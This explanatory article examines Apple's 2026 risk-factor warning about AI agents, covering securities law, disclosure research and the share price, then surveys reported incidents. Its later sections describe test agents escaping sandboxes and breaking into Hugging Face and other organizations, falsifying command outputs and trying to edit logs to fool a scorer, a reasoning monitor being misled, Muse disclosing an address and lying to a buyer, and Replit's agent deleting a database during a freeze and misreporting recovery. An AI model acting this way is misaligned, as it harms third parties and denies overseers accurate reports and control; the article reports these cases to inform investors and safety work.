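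Warnings about AI were common before agents became a prominent concern. In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation, which 38% of the companies mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity.

The count is from the year before Apple's warning, and its headline figure covers AI risks of every kind, so it cannot show how unusual Apple was in mentioning agents. But it does make it hard to argue that a company is unusually worried just because it lists AI among its risk factors.

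The count can't show how much of the increase comes from wider use of AI and how much from imitation. Wider use must explain part of it, since more companies were using AI in 2025 than in 2023. Imitation probably explains part too, because once most large companies include a paragraph on AI, a lawyer who leaves it out has to justify the omission, and adding it takes almost no effort.

Counts of this kind also miss changes in what companies write. Apple would score "yes" for its single sentence on product defects in 2024, for the separate risk factor in May 2026 and for the passage on agents in November. To capture the differences, researchers would have to record whether a company mentions agents and whether it reports an actual event. Apple would then get a "yes" for agents and a "no" for an actual event, while Alphabet would get a "yes" for both.

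## What law and research say about how much a risk factor tells investors

An investor could make a good case for reading Apple's passage on agents either as legal protection for the company or as information about it.

The warning took Apple only a few sentences and may help it defeat a lawsuit years from now. It will be hard to prove wrong because it names no product and estimates no loss. Alphabet and Anthropic had just warned their own investors about agents, which made it more awkward for Apple's lawyers to leave out a similar warning. Apple had reason to include one even if nobody there had seen an agent misbehave or thought it likely.

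But legal protection alone doesn't easily explain why Apple went so far. It already had a general AI risk factor, added in May, and could have left it unchanged. Instead, just as it was preparing to sell a more capable Siri, it told the public that agents may conceal what they do. Journalists were bound to quote this, and lawyers suing Apple could too. Companies seldom embarrass themselves without a reason, so someone at Apple may well have concluded that the risk had become material.

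The disagreement is largely about how likely Apple was to add the warning if it had learned nothing worrying. To use invented numbers, suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that Apple has seen serious misbehavior by agents in its own tests, and a 95% chance that Apple would add a warning if it had. If there was a 70% chance that Apple would have added the same warning without seeing such misbehavior, the warning should raise the investor's 10% estimate only to 13%. If that chance was 20%, the estimate should rise to 35%. The law and the research on risk factors both help to show which case is closer to the truth.

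### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995, partly because companies complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast proved wrong. The act contains a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements such as revenue forecasts and product plans. A company can use it in any of these situations:

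- It identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The shareholders cannot prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

The Ninth Circuit treats these as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings can escape liability for a forecast without the court examining what its managers believed.

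Apple invoked the act by name at the start of its 2025 annual report. It listed "could", "can" and "may" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, and referred readers to the risk factors for reasons results might differ from those statements. The risk factors therefore serve as the cautionary language for forecasts elsewhere in the report. The act also lets executives rely on the risk factors when they make spoken forecasts, if they tell listeners where to find the written warnings.

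Apple's forecasts of its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of making its products, show how this works. Reuters' *Apple shares slide as higher memory costs fuel margin concerns* (2026) reports that Apple expects a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter. Apple gave the forecast a day before it filed the warning about agents, so the new passage could not have accompanied it. But suppose Apple makes a similar forecast in January and misses it because it had to refund purchases that a Siri feature made without anyone ordering them. If shareholders sued, Apple could cite its written warning that agents can complete transactions and take actions nobody authorized. With only the May text, it would have had to rely on a phrase such as "product liability", which the shareholders would have called boilerplate.

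According to the congressional report that accompanied the act, boilerplate would not satisfy the statute's requirement that warnings be "meaningful," and courts look for warnings tailored to the forecast in question. A lawyer who wants only to protect the company from liability therefore has a reason to be fairly specific. This weakens the argument that Apple's list of failures must reflect something the company had learned, because a careful lawyer would write such a list even without new facts.

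In practice, vague risk factors are often accepted as adequate too. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize longer and more standardized disclosures as inadequate. A company that reads the case law and watches its competitors will probably conclude that it should add text and rarely remove any.

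The safe harbor does not protect statements about the present. If Apple falsely told customers that Siri always asks before it buys something, no risk factor would bring that statement under the safe harbor. The safe harbor also does not prevent the SEC from bringing a case, and it excludes initial public offerings, which gave Anthropic another reason to put concrete incidents in its prospectus.

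### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can mislead investors. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by leaving something out. For example, a homeowner who pumped out the basement twice in the spring and then tells a buyer only that it "could flood" has told a half-truth.

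The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to Alphabet in 2021. In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for about three years. According to the shareholders' complaint, senior executives received an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and the company decided to keep the flaw secret. In its next two quarterly reports, the company told investors that its risk factors, which described privacy failures as something that could happen, had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October.

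The appeals court revived much of the shareholders' lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when that risk has already materialized. Alphabet had fixed the flaw before it filed the quarterly reports, but the judges did not think this defeated the shareholders' claims, because Google's business depends on users trusting it with their data. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

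Apple's business depends on the same kind of trust. EconoTimes reports that Apple also warned in November that agents that need personal information could weaken customers' confidence in its privacy protections. If one of its agents had already exposed customers' messages, Apple would therefore struggle to argue that the incident was immaterial just because engineers had since fixed the fault.

In 2023 the Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Facebook. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that the company already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on many Facebook users. Facebook replied that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. The majority held that the warning could still be misleading because Facebook had presented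 the improper access itself as hypothetical. One judge dissented on this point, essentially accepting Facebook's reading of the warning.

Facebook appealed, and the Supreme Court heard arguments on 6 November 2024. Sixteen days later it dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case, without ruling on the legal question. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore remained in force in California, where Apple has its headquarters, but did not become a national rule. Other courts have been more lenient towards companies. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, in a case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, treated risk warnings as statements about the future that give investors little information about the present.

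Both Ninth Circuit decisions only allowed the lawsuits to continue. To win at trial, shareholders must also prove, among other things, that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and that this caused their losses. But most cases that get this far end in a settlement, so companies take these rulings seriously. The SEC can also bring its own cases. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as merely hypothetical.

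These cases add a legal reason to think that no agent had caused Apple a large loss when the company wrote "may" in November. Using that word would have been risky if Apple's lawyers had known of a costly incident involving an Apple agent. But investors can't learn anything from the word about failures that nobody had reported to the people who wrote the warning.

The law also gives Apple a reason to hesitate before mentioning agents at all. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, even if the company had a duty to disclose. They need a statement that the silence made misleading. Apple's new passage could become such a statement. If an Apple agent causes serious harm next spring and the following report still describes the danger as hypothetical, shareholders could cite that description against the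 company. This added legal risk slightly favors the view that Apple had a reason for the warning beyond habit.

### Apple's disclaimer

Apple opened the risk factors in its 2025 annual report with a sentence that seems aimed at this kind of lawsuit. It wrote that its statements there are "not representations as to whether such matters have or have not occurred previously". If that applies to the November passage too, investors can't infer from the word "may" whether an agent has already misbehaved. Neither Herrera nor EconoTimes reports whether Apple kept the sentence in 2026.

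The notice at the top would probably help Apple less in court than its wording suggests. Judges ask whether the text as a whole, including the notice, would give a reasonable investor a false impression, and courts tend to give a general disclaimer little weight against a specific misleading statement. The Exchange Act also voids provisions that make investors waive its protections, although a company could argue that a sentence explaining how to read its report is not a waiver.

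Apple told investors not to infer from conditional wording that no incident has occurred, and they should take that seriously whatever the answer to the legal question. The disclaimer doesn't suggest that an incident has occurred either, since it covers earthquakes and tax disputes as much as AI.

Apple did admit past problems elsewhere in the same report. It wrote that reduced control over manufacturing "has from time to time had" a bad effect on the cost, quality or quantity of its products, and acknowledged that suppliers sometimes violate its code of conduct and that its services have not always performed as expected. Like the change of tense on component shortages, these admissions make Apple's use of "may" alone in the warning about agents somewhat more informative. But "from time to time" gives no dates or costs. A company can use such a phrase to answer the charge that it presented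 a real event as hypothetical, yet still tell investors almost nothing about the event.

Apple also warned in 2025 that its list of risks was not exhaustive. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in Fortune, reviewed the long list of risks in Apple's 10-K for 2008, which included expensive store leases, failed acquisitions and losses in a $24.5 billion investment portfolio. He noted that it left out the company's dependence on the health of Steve Jobs, its chief executive. Jobs went on medical leave two months later. A long list can omit the risk that many investors care about most, so Apple's earlier silence about agents was not good evidence that they were safe.

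Changes at the SEC could affect how much future lists of risk factors reveal. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how the board oversees it and report AI's material effects on their operations and customers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was skeptical of special rules for each new technology and argued that existing rules require companies to disclose what is material. In January 2026 he invited comments on a broad revision of Regulation S-K, with the stated aim of getting companies to disclose material information without burying it. If companies stopped listing remote dangers, a new warning would be a stronger signal. Investors would learn more about AI agents under the committee's approach, because companies would have to describe what AI had done as well as what it might do.

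### Studies of risk factors

Several studies have compared thousands of companies to test whether risk factors contain real information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years the SEC required the section. It used keywords to measure how much companies wrote about different kinds of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk, and compared the results with other evidence about each company. Riskier companies disclosed more and devoted more of the text to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors' assessments of risk and value also reflected the disclosures.

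This is the best evidence against dismissing risk factors as empty. It suggests that Apple, having started to write about agents, is probably more exposed to them than before, which fits with the new Siri. But a company can become more exposed to agents by selling more of them, even if each one is safer than last year's. Campbell and colleagues could check the text against independent measures, such as a company's debts, but no comparable public measure exists for how often Apple's agents exceed their instructions.

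Their sample is also old, and later work suggests that the signal has weakened. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that after the 2008 financial crisis, markets reacted less strongly to warnings about companies' ability to raise money. One plausible reason is that companies responded to the threat of lawsuits by listing more risks, serious or not.

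However, the threat of lawsuits does not always make disclosures worse. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) covers the years before and after the SEC made risk factors mandatory. While the section was voluntary, companies more likely to face lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote it more readably. Other companies caught up after it became mandatory. Apple is an obvious target for shareholder lawsuits, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to keep the text current, and a passage included for legal reasons can still inform investors.

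In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured the specificity of companies' risk factors. They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the risk factors to get a score. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with higher scores, and analysts were better able to assess the risks of those companies.

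The three extracts that Herrera quotes from Apple's warning about agents score zero on this measure, because their 75 words include no names, dates or amounts. In its 2025 risk factor on trade, by contrast, Apple named seven trading partners affected by new American tariffs, gave the quarter in which the tariffs began and identified the government department investigating semiconductor imports. An analyst could use those details to estimate costs, but couldn't make a similar calculation from the quoted text on agents.

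The measure scores both "conceal actions" and "issues" at zero, although "conceal actions" describes a much narrower problem. Hope and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the passage is of little use for valuing the company, but they don't show that its descriptions of failure are uninformative.

#### Changes from one year to the next

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier and scored their similarity. They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot. A portfolio based on changes in the risk factors earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, after adjustment for standard market risks. Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.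 Investors barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that most had not compared the texts.

One new passage would hardly affect Apple's score. The risk factors in the 2025 report take up about 12 pages, or 8,400 words at 700 words a page. The 75 quoted words would be less than 1% of that, and the whole passage on agents would be under 4% even if it is four times as long. The AI risk factor from May and the new text on component shortages would probably affect the score more, because the method measures how much of the text changed, not what the new words mean.

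The finding is also an average over thousands of companies, many of them small and followed by few analysts. Reporters picked out Apple's new passage within a day, so investors are less likely to have overlooked it. Profits from such patterns also tend to shrink once the patterns are public. McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published predictors of share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* and found that returns from trading on them were 58% lower after publication.

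Quarterly updates may be more revealing than annual ones, because quarterly reports only have to include material changes to risk factors. In *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* (2015), Filzen found that companies that updated their risk factors had lower returns around the filing date than those that did not, and were more likely to report bad earnings news later. This evidence applies to the AI risk factor Apple added in May. It applies much less to the warning on agents, which Apple did not add until its annual report, where a full set of risk factors is required.

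#### Studies of AI warnings

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), the largest study of AI risk factors, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, although warnings about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI were becoming more common. Many disclosures were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk.

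The tenfold increase in four years more likely reflects wider use of AI and imitation than private discoveries at thousands of separate companies. Apple could have written about agents for the same reasons. In the earlier illustration, the chance that Apple would have added a warning without bad news of its own therefore looks closer to 70% than to 20%. However, the study does not cover 2026 and was not designed to count warnings about agents that conceal their actions, which may be much rarer than warnings about AI in general.

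### The share price on 3 November

If investors had learned something important from Apple's warning, the share price might have reacted. Apple's shares fell roughly 2% on the day of the filing, but the timing makes the warning an unlikely cause.

Apple's shares began to fall before it filed the report. They were down 3% in after-hours trading on Monday 2 November, according to MarketWatch's *Apple's iPhone business is booming. Here's why the stock is falling anyway* (2026), which cited the shortage of memory chips and slower growth in services. At 8:02 on Tuesday morning, Reuters reported a fall of about 4% and attributed it to memory costs, without mentioning agents. By the end of Tuesday, the loss was smaller than it had been on Monday evening.

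Investors had good reasons to sell that were unrelated to agents. Apple reported a gross margin of 47.9% for the September quarter, about one percentage point of which came from tariff refunds. Its forecast of 45% to 46% was 1.9 to 2.9 points lower. On the September quarter's revenue of $114.5 billion, a drop of that size would reduce gross profit by $2.2 billion to $3.3 billion. Reuters reports that the forecast does include an AI expense, the cost of expanding the new Siri.

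Researchers usually study such a reaction by calculating an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose the market fell by 0.5% on a day when Apple fell by 2%, and Apple has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. The market would then explain 0.6 percentage points of the fall, leaving an abnormal return of −1.4%. This figure would still combine the effects of the margin forecast, the services results and everything in the annual report, because the formula cannot separate company news that arrives almost together.

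Even on a quiet day, the test would probably not have detected the warning's effect. Apple was worth $4.94 trillion before the fall, according to Reuters, so an ordinary 1% move in the share price changes its value by about $49 billion. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a whole quarter's profit would mean an expected loss of about $307 million. That is less than 0.01% of the company's value, and the share price can move that much in seconds for no apparent reason.

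## Reported incidents in which agents acted without authorization

Reported incidents can show whether agents do some of what Apple's warning describes. None of the best-documented incidents involved an Apple agent, and the most serious happened in security tests in which people had told the agents to attack something.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two AI models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

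On 8 July the agents began to escape by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in internal software. They reached the internet and searched for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a likely place to find it. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of its live infrastructure, using logins that its users had left exposed online and weaknesses in its own systems. They ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, in what OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events.

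METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of that report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents shared an unapproved message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

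The damage to Hugging Face was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

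Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the break-in to its own test, and it disclosed this the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity from the same test on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the agents found another way out.

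The main factual dispute is over when the unauthorized activity began. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used exposed Hugging Face logins that month, but attributes this to unrelated research and has found no evidence of a link to the July attack. California has since sued the company. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, though no court has yet tested these allegations.

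A nonprofit law group had already sued OpenAI in September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Axios, 2026). The suit relies partly on a California law, in force since 1 January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The California law would also stop Apple from using that defense in a California court if one of its agents harmed somebody.

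### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth, from January 2026.

Each task was a "capture the flag" exercise, built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that customers get.

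- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs its chain of thought eventually recognized that the system was real, but it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. The code was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database.
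- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when its chain of thought concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the first incidents when it went public. Neither had noticed anything.

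Anthropic has changed its explanation for these cases since July. It first called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defense and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

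Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questioning, it was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic still maintains that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

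Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported them on 4 August. This incident is harder to blame on a misconfigured test, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Meta's Muse and the keyboard buyer

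The best-known case involving an ordinary consumer task is much smaller. In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was using Muse to help sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian's report, states that when a buyer named Usman asked about the keyboard, Muse replied that it was still available, agreed on a price and sent Robb's address.

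Usman arrived a few hours later with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The family left after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse apologized in Robb's name, claiming he had "got tied up". Nobody lost money, but a stranger now had Robb's home address, which could have been dangerous for a seller hiding from a violent former partner.

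Robb posted screenshots online, and The Guardian reported the case on 28 September. In October, Sataua (2026) used the case in a Fortune article, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, to illustrate the privacy risks of AI assistants.

Robb told The Guardian that he had set his home as the pickup point but had not authorized Muse to tell buyers where it was. Meta was investigating by 28 September. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, found it unclear whether the agent had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. The answer depends on a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had expected to be asked for approval again before anyone visited.

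If permission to reply to buyers includes permission to arrange a pickup, Muse did not exceed its permissions, and the fault is that Meta defined them too broadly. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but a model can produce a confession as easily as an excuse, and neither is good evidence of what Robb's settings allowed.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing in the live system.

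Lemkin described the episode publicly as it happened, and Replit's chief executive apologized. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state, but he tried it and recovered the data.

The agent gave Lemkin false information about his own system, but accounts differ on whether it was trying to cover up the deletion. It had filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, which some retellings describe as an attempt to hide the damage. Lemkin had complained more generally that the agent covered up bugs with invented data, which would make the fake records part of an older problem.

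The agent had permission to write to the live database, so no technical barrier stopped it from breaking Lemkin's instruction. Replit could have prevented the deletion by denying the agent that access during the freeze, even if the model misunderstood or ignored the instruction.

### Binance's own AI tool

Agents can also cause harm when an outsider takes control of them. The Record reported in November that thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, the thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

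The dispute is over how much the tool mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in November that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack, since the other steps needed no AI. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole $6.3 billion as damage done by an agent. "Hijacking" could also mean that the attackers used prompt injection, or that they took over an account that controlled the tool.

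*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant. Security researchers looking for flaws used an email containing hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

### How the cases match Apple's clauses

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models' abilities and two from companies that reported anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use.

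| Apple's warning | Real use | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accessing systems without authorization | No clear example among the prominent cases | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations |
| Executing or altering code | Replit's agent deleted a live database | OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
| Sending messages or completing transactions | Muse agreed a sale and arranged a pickup | Claude Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number |
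| Exceeding permissions | Disputed in the Muse case | OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox |
| Defying directions or resisting instructions | Replit's agent broke a code freeze | No clear example of an agent refusing to stop |
| Concealing actions | Brief accounts, some of them disputed | OpenAI's agents falsified some records |
| Inaccurate or deceptive outputs | Muse told a buyer that the seller was home | OpenAI's agents produced false command outputs |
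| Malicious inputs | Possibly Binance's tool | Researchers manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot |

The evidence for unauthorized access is strong because two companies have admitted, against their own interests, that their models entered other people's systems. The evidence for unwanted messages and altered code is also good, and it comes from people using publicly available products. Apple could have written those parts of its warning using only public information.

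The evidence for "resisting instructions" is weaker. The Replit case fits "defying directions" well, because Lemkin had given a clear order. But in none of the prominent cases did a person tell an agent to stop and the agent resist. The closest case came in early July, when OpenAI closed one route out of its sandbox and agents soon found another. Those agents had run into a technical barrier, but nobody had told them to stop. One of Anthropic's models even tried to abandon its task and could not.

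#### Concealment

Concealment is the least documented behavior outside tests, although the evidence from tests is striking. According to Greenblatt, some of OpenAI's agents found a way to run one command while the record showed another. Investigators found false output of this kind in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they had. The agents also tried to edit logs afterward, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original records behind the transcripts.

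These agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to disqualify them if it detected cheating. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the false outputs investigators found were tests that were easy to spot. A customer still has reason to worry, because a record altered to mislead a scoring program can also mislead a person who reads it later.

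An agent can also defeat supervision without hiding anything. Anthropic tested whether a new monitoring program that reads models' chains of thought would have caught its incidents. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. A person who supervises an agent by reading its explanations could make the same mistake.

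The METR list suggests that agents conceal their actions in real use as well as in tests. Of its 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with deception, and in five of those the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR's tests and the anonymous companies account for 20 of the 44, so at least five of the 25 must come from the public documents. But METR notes that many public accounts contain very little information, and "real use" can include work by an AI company's own staff. None of the agents on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

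The Muse and Replit cases come from outside the AI laboratories. Muse misled the buyer, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Both cases support Apple's warning about "inaccurate or deceptive outputs". Neither clearly shows an agent concealing what it had done, because Muse may have had no instruction to notify Robb and nobody has established why Replit's agent invented its records.

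### Why the cases don't give a rate

These reports don't show how often agents act without authorization, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. The Guardian reported that people had downloaded Muse 3 million times within days of its release. If each download led to one task and Robb's was the only serious failure, the rate would be one in 3 million. If another 999 people had similar trouble and never told a journalist, it would be one in 3,000. The published facts are consistent with either rate.

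Anthropic's first review comes closest to a real rate. It found six runs with intrusions among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. This figure is shaky because the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity. Dividing seven runs by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because the larger collection covers many other kinds of work in which Claude was not trying to break into anything.

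If 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, the failure rate appears to be 58%. But the agents were reading each other's messages and sharing tools and passwords, so a discovery by one agent quickly changed what hundreds of others did. That makes the attack more alarming as a single event, but the 58% is weak evidence of how an agent working alone would behave.

#### Who looks and who tells

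Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, but the company did not start looking for incidents until OpenAI's announcement in July. Without that search, the public might never have heard of any of the four incidents.

Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Of the 24 public cases on METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This difference reflects how much Anthropic writes about its models' failures and isn't evidence that Claude causes seven times as much trouble as OpenAI's models. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

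First reports can also be incomplete. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Only the later assessment mentioned that the model had deleted records.

Aviation and healthcare handle this better. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points to their formal reporting systems, which collect near-misses as well as accidents and let investigators look for patterns across many events. A near-miss with an agent usually leaves no public trace. If Usman had asked Muse for the address and then changed his mind about the keyboard, Robb might never have learned that his agent was giving it out.

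#### Test conditions

The most serious incidents happened under conditions that few customers would create. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to carry out attacks and had removed protections that normally block such behavior. OpenAI writes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic found that the security filters on one of its newer models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the filters in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two.

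These are the companies' own judgments after the fact. They suggest that an iPhone owner who asks an agent to rebook a flight is much less likely to start a cyberattack than the summer's headlines implied. But tests can make agents look safer than they are, because a test agent has no access to a family's photos or bank card, and specialists may be watching it. Robb's agent invited a stranger to his home during an ordinary task, with no team of engineers involved.

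### The European Commission's response

The summer's incidents have already created the kind of regulatory trouble Apple describes in its filing. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August it has been able to investigate and fine their developers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

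Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. As of 6 December it had not opened any. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organizations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

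The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that get out of a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts had already doubted in October that the act reaches that far. A company would struggle to claim the research exemption if its agent broke into someone's system from a customer's phone.

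## Experiments on whether agents deceive, hide actions or exceed instructions

Unlike reported incidents, controlled experiments can measure how often agents fail. Most of the 2026 experiments tested agents on coding and office work, not on phones, and none of those described here tested an Apple agent. The experiments provide good evidence on misleading reports, unrequested actions and prompt injection, but much less on deliberate concealment.

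### Inaccurate and deceptive reports

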